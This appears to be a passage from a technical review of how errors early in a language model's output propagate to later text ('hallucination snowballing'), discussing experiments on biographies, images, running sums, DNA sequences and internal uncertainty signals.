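The choice of people matters even more, because everyone in the set has a Wikipedia page and GPT-4o's original first sentences were 97% accurate. A false version of one of those sentences contradicts things the model has learned. When the prefix placed Trivisonno in Cincinnati, the model could still connect his name with a Cleveland station. But if the prefix calls Varnholt a botanist, the model has learned nothing that would connect the name with land surveying.

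It also matters whether experimenters plant an error or the model generates it. A planted error can be a statement that the model would almost never have produced. Errors the model generates are usually statements to which it assigned a fairly high probability, so it is unlikely to have learned anything that strongly contradicts them. Planted errors about familiar people are therefore the easiest to recover from, and the finding that they don't spread doesn't necessarily apply to errors a model generates about obscure people.

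A model that knows nothing about Varnholt will get most of her biography wrong whatever its first sentence is, so an early error can't lower its accuracy much. Errors therefore don't necessarily do the most damage when the person is most obscure. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that every later claim depends on the person's profession, and that all of these claims are false if the model follows a planted wrong profession.

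| Person | Later claims true without the error | How often the model follows the error | Fall in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 90% | 5% | 4.5 points |
| Lesser-known | 50% | 50% | 25 points |
| Very obscure | 10% | 90% | 9 points |

In this example, the error does the most harm to the biography of the lesser-known person. The model has learned enough about that person to write a partly true biography, but not enough to stay accurate after a false start. Real numbers could be quite different. The example shows only that, as people become more obscure, a model can become more likely to follow an error while having less accuracy to lose.

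### Errors that contradict a picture

Images make it easier to test whether contrary information protects a model, because the evidence against the error is in the prompt. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 4,973 questions about photographs. For each question, ChatGPT wrote a false description of the photograph that supported a wrong answer. The researchers asked each question both on its own and after inserting this description as an earlier turn in the conversation.

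All the open models did much worse after the false description. LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, answered 71% of the questions correctly without the description and 15% after it. CogVLM fell from 75% to 3%. The smallest drop among the open models was 31 percentage points. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images, fell only from 60% to 52%. It switched to the planted answer on 23% of the questions it had answered correctly without the description, while LLaVA-1.5 did so on 78%. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4V corrected some of the false descriptions.

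The models also followed false text that they had written themselves. In a smaller study, Zhong and colleagues used false descriptions produced by GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2, and chose questions that the models could answer correctly without the descriptions. When the prefix contained the model's own false description, more than 59% of the answers agreed with it.

Most of these models followed the text even though they had the photograph throughout. Having the right information is therefore not enough to stop a model from repeating an error, and GPT-4o's return to Cleveland may depend on the model's strength as well as on Trivisonno's fame. But every question in these experiments is about the detail that the description got wrong. The experiments don't measure whether a model that repeats this error would also make more mistakes about the rest of the picture.

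*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in six-turn conversations about an image. The third question assumes something false about the image, the fourth refers to that false detail with a word such as "it", and the fifth asks the model to draw a conclusion from it. In the sixth turn, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
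|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 51% | 11% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 47% | 49% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 61% | 65% | 76% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the fall in the middle turns to false text that accumulates and suppresses the evidence from the image. The results for Gemini fit this account, but the questions also differ from turn to turn, and the fifth may be harder than the first and the sixth easier. Accuracy had already dropped sharply for all the models in turn 2, before any false premise appeared. The false premise also comes from the user, so a model may accept it because agreeing is polite or because users are usually right about what they are looking at.

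GPT-5 answered turns 3, 4 and 5 all correctly in 23% of the conversations, compared with the 12% expected if its errors in those turns were independent. Its errors therefore cluster within conversations. Early errors may cause later ones, or some images may be more confusing than others. Comparing these conversations with ones that have the same images and later questions but no false premise in turn 3 would separate the two explanations.

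### Crossing the type of error with rarity

An experiment on rare facts would insert wrong birth years and professions into biographies of well-known, lesser-known and very obscure people. Page views are a convenient measure of fame, but asking the model about each person in separate prompts would show more directly which facts it gets right.

The experimenters would also write a third version of each biography, with the opening reworded but still true. Zhao and colleagues' falsified sentences changed which facts the model mentioned afterwards, and some of that change might come from the new wording. Comparing the false version with the reworded one would isolate the effect of falsehood. The model would generate several continuations of each version, because a single one might follow the error or ignore it by chance.

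They would then count new errors at different distances from the planted one. Asking the model about each later error in a fresh session, as Zhang and colleagues did, would separate the claims it can reject from those it has no information about. Only the first kind would count as hallucination snowballing.

In text about obscure people, the experimenters should also correct the model's own errors and compare the continuations with and without the corrections. Chakrabarti intervened after models made their own errors, but he changed their token probabilities and left the false words in place, so his experiment did not test the effect of correcting those words.

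Such an experiment would need many biographies. Suppose 10% of claims in the next sentence are normally false and a planted error raises this to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the experiment would need about 1,800 claims in each version. At 4.4 claims per sentence, that means biographies of roughly 400 people for every combination of error and rarity, and more if errors in the same sentence tend to occur together. Zhao and colleagues covered 183 people in total.

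Checking the claims is harder still, because false claims can become more difficult to detect as later text builds on them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows false facts as language models pass their work along a chain, and GPT-4o's ability to detect these facts fell by 21 points over four stages. The paper measures whether an existing error remains detectable and doesn't count new ones, but a checker with the same weakness would miss some of the consequences of a planted profession. Even a perfect checker may find no source for a true claim about someone like Varnholt.

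Using invented people would remove this last difficulty. Experimenters could write complete lives for thousands of them, mention some once and others hundreds of times in a model's training data, and then plant errors in their biographies. They would know every correct answer and exactly how often the model had seen each fact. The model would have to be small enough to train for the purpose, so the results might not carry over to the largest systems.

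## Controlled experiments on tasks with a known answer

An error planted in a biography can change what the rest of the biography ought to say, and nobody can check every later claim with certainty. Researchers avoid both problems by giving models mechanical tasks, such as adding numbers or translating a string of letters by a fixed rule. A short program can then mark every step, and experimenters can plant errors in the model's earlier output without changing what the model should do next.

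### Adding up numbers from a dictionary

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99 as its value. At every turn, the user names a word, and the model has to add its value to a running sum and reply with only the new sum. In one of their dictionaries, "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, so the correct replies to these three words are 88, 57 and −7. A mistake that the model carries forward doesn't count as a new one. If the model wrongly replies 58 at the second turn, −6 counts as correct at the third, because 58 − 64 = −6.

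The task requires no memorised facts and no planning. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All except the two smallest were almost perfect at the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

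The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. When the user supplied the numbers and the model only had to keep a running sum, accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when the model also had to look up each value. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a later paper that also uses Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B, found that these models could keep a written counter that goes up by one at each step. It attributes the difference from Sinha and colleagues' results to the extra work in their task, which requires a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn.

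### Planting wrong sums

Accuracy could fall because the conversation grows longer or because it contains errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. They varied only the share of wrong sums in those replies and kept the length the same.

Both explanations were partly right. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the first turn, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong sums in the history rose, so the planted errors must have caused some of the later ones.

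Larger models stayed more accurate over long tasks. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong sums in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning as increasing with size, but this is hard to judge because a model that is nearly perfect after a correct history has more accuracy to lose. It is safer to conclude that size alone doesn't remove the effect.

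These models are unlikely to have detected the false sums and tried to work out the true total, which the scoring would mark as wrong. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and in a separate test under that condition even the large ones failed to add more than six values at once.

### Thinking, checking and forgetting

By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier sum was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn more independently.

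The paper also reports that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, which is puzzling. A model that ignores the earlier sums has to add up all the words again. It would then get the true total rather than a correct update of the last false sum, and that answer would be wrong by the paper's definition. Either the scoring worked differently in this test or the models used the last sum after all.

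Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same benefit. Gemma 3 models stopped reasoning after a few turns unless the conversation still contained their earlier reasoning, so Sinha and colleagues had to leave it in. In one version they changed only the answers, which then contradicted the reasoning, so in a second version they generated the reasoning by program and planted errors in it. Accuracy fell in both versions as the share of errors rose. Thinking models differ from these models in their training and in having their earlier reasoning deleted, and the experiments don't show which difference protects them.

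Instructions to check earlier work helped little. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their last sum at every turn and to recalculate the whole history if necessary. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks were so long that they soon filled the context window, the most text a model can process at once, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

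Removing old turns worked better. With Gemma 3 12B, Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the prefix, and the fewer they kept, the longer the model performed well. The model can do without the older turns because the last sum contains everything it needs from them. But removing turns also shortens the prefix, so the gain could come from less text as well as from fewer errors. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long puzzles and algorithms, compared cutting the context with splitting the task into isolated steps, and found that reliability came mainly from the isolation. A biography is harder to split this way because its later sentences have to agree with the earlier ones.

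A thinking model's reasoning is itself a long text that the model has to continue without going wrong. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If a single uncorrected error makes the total wrong, GPT-5 made about one such error per 10,000 additions. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that carried the intermediate results of an MD5 checksum, a calculation that one wrong bit would ruin, through 196 interdependent tool calls. The paper made this reliable by having the model repeat the elementary operations and comparing the results. Both examples show that models can keep errors out of a long text, but neither measures what happens after an error gets in.

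### Failed agents

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They searched other researchers' annotations of failed attempts by AI agents on three benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that agents did this in 48% of the failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 20% on GAIA (questions that require tools such as web search). In one case, a shopping agent got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

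These figures are much weaker evidence than the planted sums. An agent that can't do a task will fail repeatedly whether or not its earlier failures influence it, and nobody reran these attempts with the mistakes removed. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging individual steps is subjective in such tasks. They also note that real tasks, unlike the running sum, offer many possible actions and often several valid plans, so doing well at addition doesn't guarantee success at them. Another limitation they list is that their measure of task length gives no credit for a mistake the model later corrects. They present their results as observations about current models, which further training could change.

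### Six tasks and more than 50 models

Amit and colleagues built a benchmark called SALT from tasks that each have one long correct answer. The six main tasks are two kinds of matrix calculation, predicting the output of a program, logical deduction, listing certain words from a passage in order, and translating a DNA sequence. A scoring program splits each answer into units, such as the numbers in a matrix, and checks each unit against the correct one.

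Across more than 50 models, later units were less accurate than earlier ones. Accuracy was also strongly related to the share of earlier units that were wrong. When that share was 15%, only about half of the following units were right. This figure combines finished answers from strong and weak models on easy and hard problems, so, like the error counts in biographies, it doesn't show that early errors cause later ones.

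SALT's marking can also make a single omission look like a lasting collapse. It compares units by position, so if a model leaves out one unit, everything after it moves up a place and correct units count as wrong. Amit and colleagues also tried a method that allows for such shifts, and it changed the results for some tasks.

In these finished answers, thinking models seemed no more resilient to earlier mistakes than other models, which appears to contradict Sinha and colleagues. But a problem that is hard throughout would produce the same pattern even in a model unaffected by its own errors. Sinha and colleagues planted the errors themselves, which gives better evidence on this point, although they tested only one family of thinking models on one task.

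### Changing letters in a DNA sequence

Amit and colleagues ran their own intervention on the DNA task, in which the model has to swap A with T and C with G throughout a sequence. The sequences average about 97 letters, and the models got only 38% of the letters right on average. Each correct letter depends only on the corresponding letter in the prompt, so changing one letter of the answer doesn't affect what the others should be.

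The researchers took a model's own answer up to a certain letter and corrected some wrong letters or replaced some correct ones with random wrong ones. They then had the model write the next letter again and compared it with what the same model wrote after the unedited text. They collected about 51,000 results from 4,910 starting points.

They found that the correctness of the whole prefix mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. With the other factor held constant, the next letter was 37 percentage points more likely to be correct when the whole prefix was right than when it was all wrong, and 19 points more likely when the last ten letters were all right than when they were all wrong. But the whole prefix contains many more letters, so each one has less effect. After 50 letters, a single old error makes up 2% of the prefix and lowers the accuracy of the next letter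 by about 0.7 points. An error among the last ten lowers it by the same 0.7 points plus another 1.9. A recent error therefore lowers accuracy more than an old one, and old errors matter mainly because there can be many of them.

The table shows the average change in accuracy after each kind of edit, again with the other factor held constant.

| Part of the prefix edited | After repairs | After corruption |
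|---|---|---|
| Whole prefix | +8.3 points | −21.4 points |
| Last ten letters | +2.5 points | −16.4 points |

The small gain from repairs suggests that the models would have made many of their later errors anyway. The large loss from corruption may partly reflect the kind of errors planted. Amit and colleagues note that their random wrong letters may have different effects from the errors models make naturally. If a model finds the next letter to translate by matching its recent output to the prompt, a few false letters could also send it to the wrong part of the sequence. A model writing a biography has no such sequence to follow, so it would not make this kind of error.

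Amit and colleagues also estimated the effect of length, after allowing for the correctness of the prefix. Accuracy fell by 43 points as the answer got longer, with 95% of the fall complete by about the 67th letter. They conclude that errors in the prefix affect what follows, while length has a limited additional effect. But by their figures, length seems to matter at least as much, since accuracy differed by only 37 points between a wholly wrong prefix and a wholly right one. Even with a fully correct prefix, their statistical model predicts a fall from 92% at the start to 23% at the longest lengths. The fall may have levelled off because there was little accuracy left to lose. They did not vary length experimentally, so these figures are less certain than those for planted errors.

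### Repeating an earlier answer

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of a prefix that contains a wrong answer to the same question the model has to answer. In the experiments above, the wrong sums and letters were answers to earlier steps. In one version of the test, the user asks a question, the model appears to have answered it wrongly, and the user asks again without saying that anything was wrong. In another, the user suggests the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on 43 questions about shapes, for which the planted answer was usually the model's own most common mistake.

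| Model | Nothing planted | Two earlier wrong answers | Wrong suggestion from user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

Politeness towards the user can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 and Gemini lost slightly more accuracy when the wrong answer seemed to be their own. After two earlier wrong answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 5 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 29.

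On multiple-choice tests, Nam and colleagues varied how many times three small open models appeared to have already given the same wrong answer. Gemma 2 2B's average accuracy fell from 41% to 24% after one wrong answer and to 16% after five. Qwen3 4B's fell from 65% to 59% and then to 49%. Accuracy dropped with each repetition, but the first wrong answer caused the largest drop.

Most of the resulting errors were copies of the planted answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, between 65% and 94% of wrong answers matched the planted one after five repetitions, depending on the model. With three wrong options per question, a third would match by chance. Models also copy correct answers. After seeing a correct program five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program in all 50 attempts at three of five coding problems. The experiments show that models tend to repeat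 an answer in the prefix, but they don't show that a wrong answer leads to mistakes about other things.

Nam and colleagues conclude that being able to solve a question normally gives a model little protection from earlier wrong answers, although they had expected models to resist wrong answers on such questions. They ranked questions by accuracy with and without planted wrong answers, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With two wrong answers, agreement was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For seven small open models, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.47, and it was lower for all seven with ten wrong answers.

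That fits GPT-4.1 and the small models better than it fits Claude and Gemini. But agreement between rankings doesn't measure protection directly. If a planted answer halved the accuracy on every question, the rankings would agree perfectly, even though the model lost the same share of its accuracy on the questions it knew best as on the others. A better test would compare the losses on questions the model almost always gets right with the losses on questions it often gets wrong.

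Thinking doesn't reliably prevent this kind of copying. Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost 27 points when it could use up to 2,048 tokens to think. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the prefix lowered performance by 10% to 20%. The new attempts tended to contain errors similar in structure to those in the failed ones. The effect persisted even when a model received outside feedback or successfully checked the earlier attempt itself. Qwen3's thinking mode may have protected it so well in the running-sum task because an old sum is not a possible answer to the new question.

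### Training against planted answers

Nam and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train three small models on questions with wrong answers planted in them, and compared them with models given the same training without the planted answers. Training with planted answers raised accuracy by a relative 43% on average when the test questions came with earlier wrong answers, and by 60% when they came with wrong suggestions from the user. The gains were uneven. On three reasoning tests with earlier wrong answers, Qwen3 4B averaged 58.4% after training with planted answers and 58.6% after training without them.

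Gemma 2 2B improved most strikingly. With three wrong answers planted in the prefix, it solved 34% of the GPQA Diamond questions, compared with 4% after ordinary training. But 34% is suspiciously high, because before any training the model had solved only 14% with nothing planted. A model that ruled out the planted answer and guessed among the other three would score about 33%. The training may have taught Gemma to avoid any answer in the prefix, which would be harmful when that answer is right. A test with correct answers in the prefix would show whether it had learned this.

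Training with planted errors also had little benefit when the models made their own mistakes. Nam and colleagues let the models try each question three times, with their earlier attempts in the prefix. In five of six comparisons, the models trained with planted errors scored within two points of those with ordinary training. Nam and colleagues note that a model may fail again because it can't solve the problem, and learning to ignore a wrong answer doesn't help with that.

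### Long and short memory for errors

The DNA results seem to conflict with the biography results. Zhao and colleagues found that an error in GPT-4o's biographies predicted an error in the next claim but almost nothing about later claims. In the DNA task, errors anywhere in the prefix affected the risk of another error. The conflict may arise partly because the biography analysis was less sensitive. One old error among 50 letters shifts the risk for the next letter by less than a percentage point, and measuring autocorrelation in the biographies could easily miss an effect that small.

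A better comparison adds up the small effects. Suppose that the risk of an error rises in proportion to the share of errors in the prefix, and let $s$ be the difference in risk between a wholly wrong prefix and a wholly right one. If two answers of $n$ units differ by $D_n$ errors, the next unit is more likely to be wrong in the worse answer by $sD_n/n$. The expected difference therefore grows as follows:

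$$D_{n+1} = D_n\left(1 + \frac{s}{n}\right)$$

If the answers differ by a single planted error at unit $k$, this gives approximately

$$D_n \approx \left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^s$$

When Amit and colleagues did not separate out the last ten letters, they estimated $s$ at 0.42. At that value, an error planted at letter 20 would lead to about one more by letter 100. The number of extra errors keeps growing in this model, but more and more slowly, because each error becomes a smaller part of the prefix as the prefix gets longer. In the two-state chain, the number soon stops growing, and in the model where old errors never lose their weight, it grows exponentially. The overall error rate still levels off here. If it is 5% after a fully correct prefix, it settles at 5% divided by $1-s$, or 8.6%.

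Zhao and colleagues falsified the first sentences of biographies, planting about 0.6 errors among the first four or five claims. By the same formula, if $s$ were 0.42 in biographies too, these errors would have caused about 1.3 more in the 59 claims that followed, lowering precision by about two points. Precision instead rose slightly, and the sample was large enough that chance is unlikely to have hidden such a fall. The biography result therefore conflicts with an $s$ of 0.42, at least for GPT-4o and people with Wikipedia pages.

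A likely reason is that the DNA task is repetitive. Every letter requires the same operation, so each earlier letter is an example of how to write the next one, and a false letter is a bad example. In a biography, a wrong birth year doesn't show the model how to describe a career. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o is stronger than many of the models in SALT, some of which have only half a billion parameters. To help separate these explanations, researchers could give the same models a list of 50 people's birth years, some of them falsified. The list would be as repetitive as the DNA task but would consist of facts.

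The share of errors in the prefix may also matter. GPT-4o's biographies are mostly accurate, so false claims never make up much of the prefix. In a biography of an obscure person, more than half of the claims may be false. If the estimate from the DNA task applied to such a biography, raising the share of errors from 10% to 60% would lower the accuracy of the next claim by 21 points.

There is little reason to expect the same number for rare facts, however, because these tasks don't require the model to recall any. The dictionary or the pairing rule is in the prompt, so a model that has just made a mistake can check it again. A wrong letter also has no implications for the next one, unlike a wrong profession in a biography. A model that has made up Ilse Varnholt's profession has nothing to check it against, so the error could persist longer than a wrong sum.

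## The model's probabilities and internal states after an error

Wrong totals in the prefix made later additions less accurate, but a wrong city in the first sentence of a biography did not make the rest less accurate. An error can affect later text in several ways, which may differ by task. The model's internal states and next-token probabilities offer some evidence about what happens after an error.

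### Consistency, imitation and association

A model may keep later sentences consistent with a premise already in the text. Human authors seldom contradict themselves within a page, so a model trained on their writing will describe a botanist's career once the text has called someone a botanist. The model may also imitate an author who makes mistakes, because a passage full of errors looks like careless writing, which usually goes on to contain more errors. Or it may produce facts that appeared alongside individual words in the training data, regardless of how the sentence uses those words.

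Adding different sentences to Ilse Varnholt's biography would help tell these mechanisms apart. The table shows whether each sentence would make later false claims more likely if each mechanism acted alone.

| Sentence in the prefix | Consistency | Imitation | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She was a botanist." (false) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "She was born in 1911." (false, but implies little) | No | Yes | Hardly |
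| "She never worked as a botanist." (true) | No | No | Yes |

Sinha and colleagues' results on running sums suggest that models imitate their earlier errors, because a wrong total doesn't make the next number harder to add correctly. Zhao and colleagues' results are evidence against imitation, since most of the errors they planted in first sentences had few implications and did no measurable harm. Imitation may matter mostly in repetitive tasks.

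Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose a broader form of imitation. They suggest that truthful authors share features, such as a formal style, that form a persona, and that a model can infer from the prefix whether the author is truthful and continue accordingly. They tested Alpaca, an early chatbot, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A simple classifier could predict from the model's internal state at the end of the question whether the coming answer would be truthful. Its F1 score was about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable.

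Training Alpaca on true answers raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and training it on false answers lowered the share to 10%. Truthfulness can therefore carry over from one subject to another, but training changes the network, whereas an error in a biography changes only the prefix. A test that put true answers to other questions in the prompt is a closer parallel. Twenty such examples made Alpaca substantially more truthful, but ten did not. The examples may also have taught it to answer "no", which is often correct in TruthfulQA.

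Joshi and colleagues also trained a small network on equations from fictitious authors, some reliable and some not. Just before the network answered, its internal state contained both the true and the false result, and it gave the true one for reliable authors and the false one for unreliable authors. If large models work this way, an early error could lead a model to state a falsehood even though it has also computed the truth, which would be hallucination snowballing. But the paper deliberately leaves out facts that models make up themselves, such as Varnholt's employer, for which the network has no true answer to choose.

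Association could explain what happens instead. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, gave the open model OLMo 7B a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Adding that he never watched *The Lion King* made the model more likely to continue with Elton John, who wrote songs for the film but was not born in New York. Not having seen a film is no evidence of having written its songs, so consistency can't explain this. They measure the strength of an association as

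$$\Psi = \ln\frac{P(\text{phrase in output} \mid \text{words in prompt})}{P(\text{phrase in output})}$$

Suppose "botanical garden" appears in 0.1% of a model's biographies, but in 20% of those whose prompt contains "botanist". Then $\Psi$ is $\ln 200$, or about 5.3. The name "Ilse Varnholt" is too rare to be associated as strongly with anything, so it does little to offset the effect of "botanist".

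Sun and colleagues show that the associations of words in a prompt add up if the words act independently. Each new botanical detail would then make the next one even more likely. Independence is a poor assumption here because "botanist" and "mosses" carry much of the same information, and adding their effects would count that information twice. Their explanation for snowballing is that a false premise strengthens the association with a false answer, but they offer this as an intuition, not a proof.

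### Recognising an unknown name

A model might avoid all this if it detected that it had no information about Varnholt. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of such detection in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many components, of which only a few are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and compared the names for which a model got at least two facts right with those for which it got none.

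Some components were active almost only on known names, such as "Yellow Submarine", and others almost only on unknown ones, such as "Turquoise Submarine". The same components separated known from unknown names for all four types of name, and those that did so most clearly were in the middle layers of the network.

When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name component, the smaller model declined to answer almost every question, even about a famous basketball player. Removing the component made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer questions about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the known-name component. The changes were about twice the size of the network's normal activity in those layers, and they had less effect in the bigger model. These results show that the components can control refusal, but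 not that small natural differences between names do.

The unknown-name component also reduced later parts of the network's attention to the name when they retrieved facts. Attention weights add up to one, so the rest of the prefix must receive more. This makes little difference in a short question, but in a half-written biography of Varnholt, the rest of the prefix includes "botanist", which the model made up. An unfamiliar name could therefore make a model rely more on its own inventions.

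Ferrando and colleagues measured the components only up to the start of the answer, so their results don't show whether the unknown-name signal lasts once a model has started making up an answer. When Varnholt's name comes up again in later sentences, the signal might return each time, or the model might start to treat the name as familiar because the text around it now describes a career. Measuring the components throughout a long answer about an invented person would show which happens.

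### Uncertainty within a false passage

A model's output probabilities can also show doubt. The usual measure is entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as more tokens become plausible:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$$

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured how well entropy and similar signals separate false tokens from true ones. They used answers that four open models wrote from source documents, in which annotators had marked the false passages. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false token ranks above a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance level. Entropy scored almost 0.8 for the first token of a false passage, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens in the same passage.

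In Varnholt's biography, for example, many words could follow "she worked at the", but after "botanical" the word "garden" is nearly certain. Correct phrases also become easier to predict after they begin, which makes the score of 0.8 harder to interpret. The score compares the beginnings of false passages with all true tokens, most of which come in the middle of a phrase, so part of it may reflect the difference between starting a new detail and finishing one. Comparing only the first tokens of true and false details would remove this problem.

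Snel and Oh report the same pattern for false passages at different points in an answer. The model's uncertainty seems to return when a new false passage starts, even if it disappeared while the model was completing the previous one. However, these models were given the facts in the prompt, and they may behave differently when they have to recall them.

### Disagreement with a reference model

Entropy can't distinguish a confident truth from a confident falsehood. Chakrabarti therefore compares the model with a stronger reference model that reads the same prefix. If $p_M(x)$ is the model's probability for token $x$ and $p_O(x)$ the reference model's, their disagreement is

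$$\delta(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_O(x)$$

Suppose that only three words can follow "Ilse Varnholt was an Austrian", and that the models give them these probabilities:

| Word | Model | Reference model | $\delta$ | $\delta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| botanist | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| painter | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| surveyor | 10% | 50% | −1.61 | 2.59 |

To average over the words that the model would write, we weight each row by the model's own probability. The mean of $\delta$ is then 0.50, and the mean of $\delta^2$ is 0.98. As with any quantity, the mean square is the square of the mean plus the variance:

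$$\underbrace{0.98}_{\text{mean square}} = \underbrace{0.50^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{0.73}_{\text{variance}}$$

The mean is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which Chakrabarti calls the bias. He calls the variance the decoding risk, and it is high when the outcome depends heavily on which token the model happens to draw. In that case, the model could draw a token that is much less likely under the reference model, or one that is much more likely.

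Among Qwen3 models, the variance and the squared bias both shrank as the models grew, but the squared bias shrank faster, so the variance's share of the total rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. The reference model was Qwen3 32B, so the larger models were also closer to it in size, and the trend might differ with another reference.

Chakrabarti argues that the variance is invisible to the model. In a narrow sense this is true by definition, because one model's output probabilities can't be used to calculate another's. The bias is invisible in the same sense. But a network's internal states contain more information than its output probabilities, and they can signal a coming error. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a component that distinguished correct answers from wrong ones before the answer began, with an AUROC of 0.73.

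### From one invention to the next

Chakrabarti measured all three quantities around the first unsupported claim in an answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B, with Qwen3 14B as the reference model. The spread is the square root of the variance, and the half-life is the number of tokens it takes for the excess over the later level to halve.

| Qwen3 8B | Before | Start of the false claim | Later level | Half-life |
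|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 tokens |
| Mean disagreement | 0.29 | 1.19 | 0.38 | 2.8 tokens |
| Spread of disagreement | 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.82 | 4.4 tokens |

In the four models tested this way, entropy always halved within one token, while the two measures of disagreement took 2.5 to 4.6 tokens to halve. When the reference was DeepSeek-V3, a model from another developer, they took 0.8 to 2.7 tokens. Some of this change may be due to the noise added by matching two different token vocabularies.

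Even 4.4 tokens is short compared with the distance between claims. Qwen3 8B's 256-token answers contained about 8.5 claims, or one every 30 tokens. After 30 tokens, less than 1% of the initial rise in spread would remain, so the disturbance at the first error fades too quickly to explain much about the next claim unless that claim follows almost immediately. The levels do stay slightly higher than before the error, but possibly because details later in the answer are harder.

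Disagreement between the models can fall while the text is still false. The reference model is also conditioned on "botanist", so it may also predict a botanical garden. If both models base their predictions on the false premise, $\delta$ will be small for the errors that follow from it.

Chakrabarti also looked at the tokens between two neighbouring claims when the first was false. When the second claim was also false, 40% of these tokens in Qwen3 14B had low entropy but a wide spread of disagreement, compared with 23% when it was true. The figures were 44% and 38% for Qwen3 8B, and 45% and 47% for the 1.7B model. In the largest model, this confident text may help produce the next error, or both may be signs of the model's poor knowledge of the subject.

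His last measure of uncertainty is semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. For each false claim, a language-inference program sorted 25 answers to the same prompt by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Semantic entropy is zero if all 25 fall into one group, and 0.50 if five support the claim and 20 do neither. False claims that directly followed another false claim scored 28% to 34% lower than the first false claim in an answer. For Qwen3 8B, they averaged 0.17, compared with 0.26 for first false claims.

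Chakrabarti takes this as evidence that the model's own signals weaken after the first invention. A simpler explanation is that the 25 answers all started from the prompt, not from the false text. If one biography calls Varnholt a botanist and gives her a medal for work on mosses, the other answers probably won't mention it. They would then all fall into the "neither" group, giving the medal a semantic entropy of zero. The low score shows that the claim belongs to one particular invented story, as we would expect if it depended on an earlier error. It doesn't show how certain the model was when it wrote the claim. To measure that, he would have to draw new continuations from the point just before the medal.

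### Shrinking the variance

Chakrabarti next tested whether the variance causes later errors. While a model wrote, the reference model watched for places where its own favourite token was one that the model rated unusually low. When it found one, a program changed the model's probabilities for a window of two tokens:

$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\,e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2+\nu\delta(x)}$$

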